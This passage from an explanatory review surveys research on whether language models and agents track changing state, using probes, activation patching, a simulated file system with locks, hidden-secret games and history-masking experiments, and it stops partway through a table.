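Tang and colleagues used probes to test whether models keep track of what is in numbered boxes as they read or gather that information only when a question names a box. Each text describes seven boxes and then up to twelve changes to their contents. In one example, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. The text puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple. Most experiments used CodeLlama-13B, and some used Llama 3.1 70B or Gemma 2 2B.

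The team read the activations at the final "the" and trained three sets of probes, each with one probe per possible object. Global probes predicted which box held the object, if any, local probes predicted whether the object was in the box in question, and mention probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object. For objects that the text mentioned, CodeLlama's global probes stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer, against about 12% for guessing, while its local probes reached nearly 90%, against about 50%. The mention probes also did well, so the activations recorded which objects had appeared but not which box held each one. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

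Despite this result, the model could still carry state by storing each box's updated contents at the last sentence that changed the box, then fetching them when the question comes. Tang and colleagues therefore trained probes on the box numbers inside the sentences that describe changes. These probes were 88% accurate on mentioned objects, but mostly because they usually predicted "absent". They found only 29% of the objects present (recall), and only 13% of their "present" predictions were right (precision). At the box number in the final question, recall was 36% and precision 9%. At the next "the", recall rose to 63% and precision to 57%. The probes could therefore read a box's contents only after the question had named the box, and even then they made many mistakes.

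Once it has the question, the model might still apply the changes one at a time in successive layers. In the example, Box 1 holds a peach, then a peach and a watch, then all three objects. If the model went through these stages in order, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Instead, they did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents, but with lower accuracy. This fits a model that combines all the changes at once.

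### How a model adds and removes an object

To find out how CodeLlama handles an added object, Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads matter. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The team swapped the output of individual heads between runs on two different texts and measured the effect on the answer. They found a relay with four stages:

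- In early layers, heads at the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1" pick up where in the text the object stands.
- In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to that earlier mention of the box and collect the position.
- Heads at the final "the" then take the position from the box number in the question.
- In later layers, other heads at the same "the" use the position to find the object and raise its score as the next word.

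The relay carries the object's place in the text until its last stage, when the model looks up the word itself. Copying in activations from a text with the same kinds of sentences in a different order made the model name whatever object stood at the position those activations pointed to. The relay for objects in the opening description uses mostly different heads in its first two stages, but those heads do a similar job.

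Removal works differently. Adding a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the jar's least, so the jar fell in the ranking. It also fell, though less, when the question was about a different box. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object, which suppresses it whichever box the question is about.

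They then trained probes to classify each pair of box and object as never present, present or removed. In the removal sentence, the probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box number, but read it better at the box number. When the team erased the tag at the object's name by deleting the part of the activation that the probe used, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not change whether the model listed the object, and neither did pushing the activation there toward "present", so the model did not use the copy of the tag that the probes read best.

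In the original texts, each object is in only one box, so a rule that removes the object from every box always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the rule should fail, with 300 examples of each. They also tried erasing the tag at the best single layer in cases where the model wrongly left the object out.

| What the text does | CodeLlama-13B: object wrongly left out | Repaired by erasing the tag | Llama 3.1 70B: object wrongly left out | Repaired by erasing the tag |
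|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removes a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has one, then asks about Box 3 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removes a peach, puts it in another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The proposed mechanism predicted mistakes that ordinary scores had not revealed, which is strong evidence for it in CodeLlama. It fits Llama, the larger model, less well. Llama almost never failed when an object came back, so its 50% repair rate on this test is based on only about three cases. Repair was also rare for CodeLlama on this test, probably because the model must determine which of two sentences came later, and erasing a tag does not provide that order.

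These results suggest that the model works out the state when the question arrives instead of keeping a running record. Each removal sentence leaves a local trace in the activations as the model reads it, but probes for the accumulated changes did little better than chance. The model combines these traces by a rule that partly ignores which box each removal involved and, in CodeLlama, when it happened. A removal sentence that names an object therefore acts as a surface cue that the object is absent, and the model can fail even with every relevant sentence in its context.

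The models were weak at the task. With the prompts used for the probes, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many times its contents had changed. Llama did so in 26% to 56%. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy was 91% after one change and 57% after seven. Worked examples also seemed to alter how some models handled the removal of items. A model that tracks the boxes well might do so differently from the models that were probed.

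### When models compute the state as they read

The small models that Li and colleagues trained on permutations do have the current arrangement in their activations at every event, built up over successive layers. Their training could explain the difference from CodeLlama, because they had to output the arrangement after every event. CodeLlama learned from ordinary text and code, and nothing before the final sentence of the box texts depends on knowing what each box contains.

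Another reason, Tang and colleagues suggest, is that their texts name each object that changes place, so the model can always look up the answer in the text. By contrast, an instruction to swap places 1 and 2 does not name the objects there. Li and colleagues leave open whether models handle situations described in natural language with the mechanisms they found.

Off-the-shelf models can also encode a changing state at every token when they need it to predict the next token. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters. Each string came from a process with a few hidden states, and the current state determined the odds of the next letter. The best possible predictor tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. The team fitted probes for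 the belief state on the last quarter of each 20,000-letter string. At the best layers, the probes accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state (*R*² of 0.83 to 0.99) across 40 processes.

Their controls address several ways in which such a result can mislead:

- Probes trained on shuffled or random belief states scored very low, so the probes were not simply fitting noise.
- For some processes, the belief state contains more than the odds of the next letter, and the probes recovered the extra part in most of these.
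- Setting the activations at the last ten letters to a different belief state moved the model's predictions toward the ones that belief implied, especially in the last third of the layers. Inserting an unrelated belief did not.

The high *R*² overstates how much history the models used. Activations from strings with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high scores. The models' predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations contained better information than the predictions reflected, but they could not tell whether the extra information affects anything beyond the next letter. Reading a belief from the activations at every letter also does not show whether the model updated that belief or recomputed it from the string.

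Together, the experiments suggest that models compute a state when the next token depends on it and often don't otherwise. Probes may therefore be able to read an agent's current state only near a decision that needs it. This is an inference from three quite different tasks, and nobody has tested it directly on an agent.

### What one activation holds and what a decoder adds

A better decoder can make the state seem much more available than it is. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used short stories about four people, three objects and six rooms. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the reader has to infer that the football is in the garden too. Liu saved Qwen2.5-7B's activations from a middle layer at the end of each sentence and tried to recover the location of every object at that point.

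A linear probe on a single activation was right 42% of the time and never got a whole story right. Liu then trained separate classifiers for where each person was and who held each object, and combined their answers using the fixed rule that an object is with its holder and stays put when nobody holds it. Accuracy rose only to 46%, because the classifier for people's locations was right just 51% of the time from a single activation.

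The large gain came from using a decoder that takes earlier states into account. Liu used a conditional random field, which gives each state a score at each sentence, adds a score for each change from one state to the next, and looks for the sequence of states with the highest total.

| Decoder, using the rule for held objects | Object locations correct | Whole stories correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence on its own | 46.2% | 0.1% |
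| With fixed scores for changes of state | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| With scores that depend on the current sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |
| A recurrent network that reads all the sentences | 99.6% | 92.3% |

Fixed scores can reflect that people usually stay where they are, but they can't show when someone moves. Scores that depend on the sentence let the decoder update a person's location when the text reports a move and keep it otherwise. With these scores, the decoder reached 97.3% even without access to later sentences.

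Liu's most informative result comes from a control in which the decoder received only the input embeddings of the current sentence, the numbers that stand for its words before the language model processes them. The decoder scored 98.5%. The language model's processing therefore added nothing to the score, because the decoder could extract each event and track the state itself. For this reason, Liu does not treat the high accuracy as evidence that the language model maintains the state, although a system that reads the events and applies known rules may be useful in its own right.

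The 42% and 46% are closer to a measure of how much information one activation contains, but they come from only one layer and from simple decoders. Like the box texts, the stories also don't require the model to answer anything at the end of each sentence.

### The right value and the wrong move

A correct account of the situation helps an agent only if it affects which action the agent chooses. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined this link in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

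Luo and colleagues used two environments. In Grid, the agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a five-by-five board and can see only the four cells next to it. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits an instruction, and earns a reward between 0 and 1. They counted a run as looping if the agent ever took one action, then another, then the same two again.

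| Environment and model | Success rate or mean reward | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.509 | 8.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.250 | 36.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.293 | 29.4% |

The larger Qwen model did worse in the shop because it often kept browsing and bought nothing. Doubling the step limit to 30 barely helped.

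A looping agent has not necessarily lost track of where things are. In Grid, probes correctly labelled 96% to 98% of the cells as free, blocked or unseen, and got the whole map right 72% to 80% of the time. But the prompt lists every cell seen so far, so these results show only that the model took in the list, not that it tracked anything from its history. The example prompts give the map, the agent's position and the goal, but not the path so far. An agent that returns to a cell without having seen any new cells would get the same prompt again. If it always takes its most probable action, two bad choices in neighboring cells are enough to keep it going back and forth. Agents also looped in WebShop, even though the prompt there includes their earlier actions.

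Luo and colleagues next asked whether the activations encode how good each available action is (its "value" in reinforcement learning). In Grid, they scored a move by the length of the shortest remaining route on the map known so far, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, they compared products on the same page by letting the model continue 40 times after clicking each one and averaging the rewards. The probes used activations from before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of decisions on which the model and the probe each picked the better action.

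| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

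In Grid, the probe was right on nearly all the decisions that the model got wrong. It also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal. In WebShop, the models picked the better of two products 49% to 55% of the time, which is about chance, while the probes were right on 80% to 84% of decisions. But matching a product's words to the instruction was already a strong baseline in WebShop, so this result is weaker evidence that the models had worked out the consequences of a click.

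The gap may arise because the probe makes a judgment that the model never made. The probe was trained on labelled examples of good and bad actions, while the model had no such training on the task. The activations may contain only the information needed for the judgment, which the probe learned to combine. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers a related objection, that the representation governing action may be more distributed than the one a probe finds. It replies that a model that fails to use accurate and accessible information still has a gap between belief and action, whatever representation drives its choices. This reply works if "accessible" means that a simple probe can read the information, but it does not establish that the rest of the network could use the information as easily. The paper also found the gap when models had stated their estimates in words,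 and the limitations of a probe cannot explain that result.

### Changing the choice through the activations

If the model used the values that the probe decodes to choose its actions, changing those values should change its choices. Luo and colleagues first edited the activations in the probe's direction, by the amount needed for the probe to output the desired values, but this had little effect. Larger edits in the same direction worked at some layers, without a consistent pattern across the tasks.

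Their alternative starts from natural changes. In Grid, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. For each pair, they recorded the change in the four values the probe read, Δ*v*, and the change in the whole activation, Δ*h*. They then fitted a matrix *B* so that *B*Δ*v* came as close as possible to Δ*h* across the pairs. To favor one move over another, they chose a change in the values and added *B* times that change to the activation. In WebShop, they fitted *B* to the differences between two products on the same page.

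These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. Edits of the same size in a random direction or from a scrambled version of *B* did not. A probe finds a direction that separates good actions from bad ones, but activations may differ in many other ways when values change, and later layers may respond to those differences.

Luo and colleagues also used the probe and the edits to steer the models during whole runs. Whenever the probe's output favored a different action, the system pushed the model toward that action.

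| Environment and model | Success rate or reward, before → after | Runs with a loop, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% |

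Each Grid result covers 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS is six maps. The Grid procedure also replaced moves off the board or into known obstacles with the valid move that the probe ranked highest, so the edits may not account for the whole improvement. More importantly, the improvement does not show that the model already had a preference and failed to act on it, because pushing the model toward the probe's good choice would help even if the model had never compared the actions. Many loops also remained. Qwen2.5-7B still looped on 64 of the 100 Grid maps, even though the probe was nearly always right there.

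### What a failed probe leaves open

If a probe fails to find a fact, that is evidence against only one way of encoding it at one place in the network. In some of Li and colleagues' permutation models, a linear probe could read the arrangement of the objects from the later layers but could not read the arrangement's parity from any layer. The arrangement determines the parity, so the later layers contained the information, but not in a form that let one weighted sum separate even arrangements from odd ones.

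In the box task too, a nonlinear probe, or one that combined activations from several tokens, might have located more of the objects than the global probes did. But a more powerful probe is more likely to do the tracking itself, as Liu's decoder did. Testing such a probe on input embeddings, as Liu did, would show how much of its success came from the language model. Tang and colleagues had another reason to doubt that CodeLlama keeps a hidden record of every box. Such a record should have prevented many of the mistakes that their account of removal predicted.

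In one of Allchin's training runs, a probe could still read the state from the activations after the collapse, so a monitor that checked only whether the activations encoded the state would have missed the collapse.

These studies also cover a narrow range of models. Probing requires access to activations, so most studies use models with downloadable weights. Probing many layers of a large model also takes a lot of compute. The largest model here has 70 billion parameters, and several models date from 2023 or 2024. The strongest current agents may represent state differently. They also usually reason in writing before they act. Luo and colleagues read the activations before any reasoning, and they ran GPT-OSS, the only one of their three models with a built-in reasoning mode, at its low setting. A model about to work out the state in writing has less need to encode it beforehand.

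## Controlled tests in which the current view does not give the answer

An experimenter can test state tracking through behavior alone by announcing events without giving their results. The answer is then not in the latest observation, but it follows from the history, so a short program that replays the history can grade every response. The errors also help distinguish a model that relies on an old value from one that guesses, because the two make mistakes in different places.

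### Answering from the starting state

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, built three toy worlds of this kind. In one, people standing in a line swap places; in another, people swap the objects they hold; and in the third, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. Each prompt contained the starting state, up to ten updates and one question about the final state. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 3, all now more than two years old.

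The team also scored a *stateless baseline*, which ignores the updates and answers from the starting state. The table shows accuracy over 50 episodes of the task with objects.

| Updates | Stateless baseline | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B, told to reason in writing | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 58% | 72% | 94% |
| 3 | 37% | 38% | 86% | 100% |
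| 5 | 40% | 32% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 34% | 24% | 62% | 100% |

With three or more updates, Llama 3 70B did about as badly as the stateless baseline unless instructed to reason. This doesn't prove that it answered from the starting state, because guessing among three possible answers also succeeds about a third of the time. A variant of the task with people in a line separates the two explanations. All its questions are about pairs whose order has reversed since the start, so answers based on the starting state would always be wrong, while guesses would be right half the time. Accuracy fell most between ordinary questions and these for models that could handle a few updates but not many. Those models had probably been getting some ordinary questions right by using the starting state.

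The kind of update also mattered. A switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous setting, so only the last relevant press counts. After ten presses, Llama 3 70B, when not instructed to reason, was still right about the lights 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

GPT-4o made almost no mistakes, whether or not the prompt asked it to reason. But its answers got longer as the number of updates rose, both when the prompt asked for reasoning (a correlation of 0.91) and when it didn't (0.85). It probably wrote out intermediate steps in both conditions, so its score doesn't show that it can track ten swaps without writing them out.

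### A file system with changing locks

A cleaner comparison requires models whose written reasoning the experimenter can switch off. Mouseli and Moayedi used two such models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents in a small simulated file system. The system holds three log files and a file called report.txt, each in one of two folders and either locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns, with one command per turn. It must move every unlocked log file to the archive folder, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end.

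The first observation lists every file's lock setting. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reverses the lock on a random file and names the file, but not its new setting. The agent can also use a turn to run a command that reports one file's lock setting. All observations and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent always has enough information to work out every setting.

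The main measure is the violation rate,

*V* = eligible attempts on locked files ÷ all eligible attempts,

where an eligible attempt is a command to move or delete a file that would succeed if the file were unlocked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 570 eligible attempts in 500 episodes, 130 of them on locked files, so *V* = 22.8%.

### Reasoning now and reasoning kept from earlier

Written reasoning could help because the model works something out just before it acts, or because its earlier reasoning stays in the prompt as notes. Mouseli and Moayedi varied these two factors separately. In the table, a "reply" is the short text the model writes after its reasoning. The reply ends with the command and often includes a remark about the files.

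| Agent | No reasoning | Reasons each turn, keeps only commands | Reasons, keeps replies | Reasons, keeps replies and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning before the current command. The agents did not improve by doing less. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in 44% of the eight-turn episodes without reasoning and in 74% to 76% with it. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 35% without reasoning and in 53% to 65% with it.

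An agent that kept only its commands started each turn without its earlier conclusions, so it had to work out the state of the locks from the history or check them again. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn in that condition and about 3,600 when its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt, so it seems to have reused old conclusions when it had them. Those conclusions hardly improved its accuracy in short episodes, but they helped more in the sixteen-turn episodes, which had seven lock changes instead of three.

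Keeping old reasoning in the prompt also helped models that were not currently reasoning. On 400 saved decisions, it cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the gain came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B also moved fewer unlocked log files, 24 instead of 40. When it reasoned afresh instead, it moved 67 and committed 4 violations.

### When a note goes out of date

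A note in the prompt is a form of carried state, but it becomes wrong when an event changes the fact it records. To test what happens then, Mouseli and Moayedi took saved histories in which the agent's last note about a log file was correct, for example "beta.log is unlocked". They generated the agent's next command twice, once from the unchanged history and once after adding an announcement that the job had reversed that file's lock. The table shows how often the agent moved the file in the 75 cases per model where the note listed it as unlocked.

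| Agent, with its notes in the prompt | Note still correct | After the file became locked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file almost as often after the lock changed as before. The outdated note made this error more common, because the model moved the newly locked file only 10 times when it had no notes. Qwen3.5-9B moved it 20 times without notes and 17 times with them, so its errors don't seem to have come from the note.

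Reasoning did not always produce the right lock state either. In all 21 of its remaining errors, Qwen3-8B wrongly reasoned that a file was unlocked after the job had already reversed that file's lock earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, it even wrote that the lock had changed "again". To test whether the model was confusing the two announcements, Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each one with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4". In a side-by-side comparison, the labels cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned, but had no clear effect when it did not. Both announcements were in the prompt throughout, so the model's errors were in recomputing the state, not in remembering the events.

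### What the reasoning has to contain

Any text before the command gives a transformer more computation, so the content of the reasoning may not matter. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by inserting different kinds of text before the command in 400 saved decisions per model. The table gives violations out of eligible attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
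| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Neither dots nor fluent reasoning about a different history helped. The correct table helped less than the model's own reasoning, although it contained all the facts needed. Both models could read the table, since they answered direct questions about the locks almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, but they still moved files it listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked a lock 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. Its violation rate fell, but its number of violations rose from 21 to 32.

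Full episodes suggest the same problem. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last lock value in the prompt was "locked", which was still correct. Outdated values therefore explain few of its violations in ordinary play, although they misled it badly when the experimenters made a note go out of date. Reasoning seems to have helped the model both keep track of the lock values and connect them to the rule about which files it could move.

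### Exchanging the reasoning

If a model's command depends on the content of its reasoning, then giving it reasoning about a different situation should change the command. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and the lock did not change afterward. Each model wrote reasoning for both versions, and the researchers then swapped the two texts.

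With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of the 114 unlocked versions and in none of the locked ones. When it received the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 cases. Changing the history while holding the reasoning fixed changed the outcome in at most two pairs. The command followed the reasoning even when the prompt included a correct description of the lock in plain words.

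Changing only the statements about the lock in the reasoning altered the decision in just one pair. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with a plan to leave it alone, and the agent did so. The command therefore appears to depend on the conclusion or plan the reasoning reaches, not on each fact along the way.

In a harder set of pairs, the file's lock changed once, so the value in the opening list was out of date. The table shows in how many pairs the model moved the file.

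| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: file now locked | Qwen3-8B: file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B: file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B: file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 98 of 303 | 13 of 303 |
| The model's own | 4 of 122 | 37 of 122 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |
| Written for the other version | 39 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 12 of 303 | 7 of 303 |

Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked than when it was unlocked, as they would if they relied on the opening list. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B correctly distinguished the two versions. Qwen3.5-9B mostly stopped moving the file in both, and did not check the lock more often.

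### What the models answer about the locks

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They scored each answer as

*s* = log *p*("locked") − log *p*("unlocked"),

so a higher score means that the model leaned more toward "locked". They summarized the scores by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlocked file, with ties counting as half. Suppose two locked files score 3 and −1, and two unlocked files score 1 and −2. The locked file has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to point the wrong way.

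| Model | Last written value | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Still correct | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outdated | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Still correct | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Outdated | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers followed the written value, so they were nearly perfect while the value was correct and worse than chance once it was outdated. Reasoning largely corrected this. Reasoning also greatly reduced Qwen3.5-9B's violations, but it did not improve that model's answers about changed locks. The safer behavior must therefore have come partly from something other than better knowledge of the locks, such as caution about moving files.

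The answers about a lock also depended on different parts of the prompt from the commands. To show this, Mouseli and Moayedi used *activation patching* (copying activations between runs). They ran each model without reasoning on two histories, one with a locked file and one with the same file unlocked, and copied part of the first run into the second. The share of the difference that a patch recovers is

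*R* = (*x*patched − *x*unlocked) ÷ (*x*locked − *x*unlocked),

where *x* is either the score *s* or the log-probability of the command to move the file. A patch with no effect gives *R* = 0, and one that reproduces the locked history's output gives *R* = 1.

For the command, patching the history after the statement of the lock recovered up to 0.57 of the difference in Qwen3-8B's middle layers and 0.39 in Qwen3.5-9B's. For the answer, it recovered at most 0.19 and 0.06 in those layers, while patching the words of the question recovered up to 0.72 and 0.75. The models seem to have retrieved the lock's value for the answer mainly after reading the question, much as CodeLlama did with the boxes. The command relied more on information already spread through the history. That information could be outdated. When a lock had changed and both outputs followed the old value, patching the history recovered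 0.81 and 0.86 of the difference in the command.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments used four files, at most seven lock changes and two small models from one developer. The whole history stayed in the prompt, so the experiments don't show what happens when a harness removes part of it. Reasoning helped at every size of Qwen3 that Mouseli and Moayedi tried, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but it helped the largest model least, by 11.5 percentage points. Much larger models may depend less on written reasoning in a task this simple.

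Language models still have trouble with changes of state. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which measures how well language models can simulate an environment, tested seven large models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the right configuration of the environment in 99% to 100% of cases where the state stayed the same, but in 19% to 25% of cases where it changed. The high score is not evidence of tracking, because a program that copied the old configuration would get every unchanged case right and every changed case wrong. The low score doesn't show how often an agent would act wrongly, since choosing one safe command usually requires less information than describing the whole environment.

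### Secrets that nobody wrote down

In the file system, the history always determines the locks, but when a chatbot hosts Hangman, part of the state, such as the secret word, may not be in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues study tasks in which an agent must choose a secret, keep it out of the conversation and give replies that fit it. They prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot guarantee all three.

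Suppose "cat" and "dog" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses the letter A. If the secret word is "cat", the host must show an A in the second place, and if it is "dog", the host must say there is no A. As in other aliased situations, the agent has the same input either way, so it cannot be sure of replying correctly in both cases. Writing the word into the conversation would solve this but reveal the word to the player.

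The proof rules out an agent that can commit itself to either word, but an agent could still avoid contradicting itself. A host that used "dog" in every game would be consistent without remembering anything. A host could also work out at each turn which words still fit, pick one at random and answer accordingly. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, simulated the second kind of host for Bulls-and-Cows, in which the player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses both against this host and against one that had chosen a number. We therefore cannot tell from the outcomes of games whether a consistent host ever had a secret.

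Such a host has to recompute the possibilities from the whole history at every turn, and small lapses accumulate. In the simulation, a host that took the history into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games. On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. It contradicted itself in all five, with the first contradiction in each game coming between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were correct. Five games on one account are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they show that the problem persists in a current product.

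Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models could hold a choice they hadn't written down. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, and repeated this many times for each of the ten numbers. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the question, its probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For 11 models the total was below 0.05, because they almost always answered "no". A total near 1 would not have proved that a model had chosen a number, since answering "yes" at random a tenth of the time would give the same result.

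Another of their tests was a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number left equals one that it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, models named matching numbers in 0% to 26% of attempts. Among models built to reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 97% of the time, but o4-mini only 36%. A model can succeed without remembering its original numbers, because the trick works with any four. It can choose them when the final question arrives and work through all the steps in its reasoning.

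### Giving the agent a private memory

Baldelli and colleagues propose private notes, a block of text that the user cannot see and that the harness puts back into the prompt at every turn. They compared these notes with other kinds of memory in Hangman and in a game where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked about each of five candidates that fit the conversation. The model passed only if it had kept the secret out of the conversation, confirmed the one it revealed and rejected the other four. The table gives the range of pass rates across four models (GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Qwen3 32B and 235B). For private notes, it covers only the method in which the model rewrote the whole note at each update. Two other methods edited parts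 of the note, and their lowest pass rate in Hangman was 6% when updates were optional and 30% when they were required.

| What the model can use at each turn | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and a commercial or research memory system | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that it updates when it chooses | 12–78% | 14–50% |
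| Private notes that it must update after every reply | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Models nearly always failed Hangman when given only the public conversation, but the same weights usually passed with a short private note, so the failure came from what the harness kept. The four existing memory systems did not help much because they stored facts from the public conversation, such as that the player wanted to guess the letter H, but not the secret word. Keeping all the reasoning worked well in Hangman but used about ten times as much context as the private notes, which were usually under 100 tokens.

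Having a place to store the secret was not always enough for a model to pass. Qwen3 32B passed the illness game at most 20% of the time with any of the memories, and without one it often failed by naming the illness openly. The secret never changes in either game, so a correct note about it stays correct. The notes in the file system were harder to keep correct because a later event could make them wrong.

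## Experiments that remove the history or supply the state

In the games with secrets, the same model could pass or fail depending on what the harness kept in its context. Researchers make similar changes to study ordinary tasks. They remove part of the history and measure how much worse the agent does, or they supply a correct account of the current state and measure how much better it does. If the agent does worse, it was probably using what was removed. If a supplied state helps, the agent was probably not working out the state well enough on its own. Neither inference is certain, because an agent can manage without its history for reasons unrelated to tracking, and supplying the state usually changes more than the information the agent has.

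### Hiding old observations

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested removing parts of an agent's history as it worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. In preliminary runs, observations such as source files and test logs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. *Observation masking* keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions, but replaces observations older than the latest ten with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The team compared masking with keeping the full history, and with having a language model summarize the older turns.

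| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, old observations masked | Solved, old turns summarized | Cost per issue, full → masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
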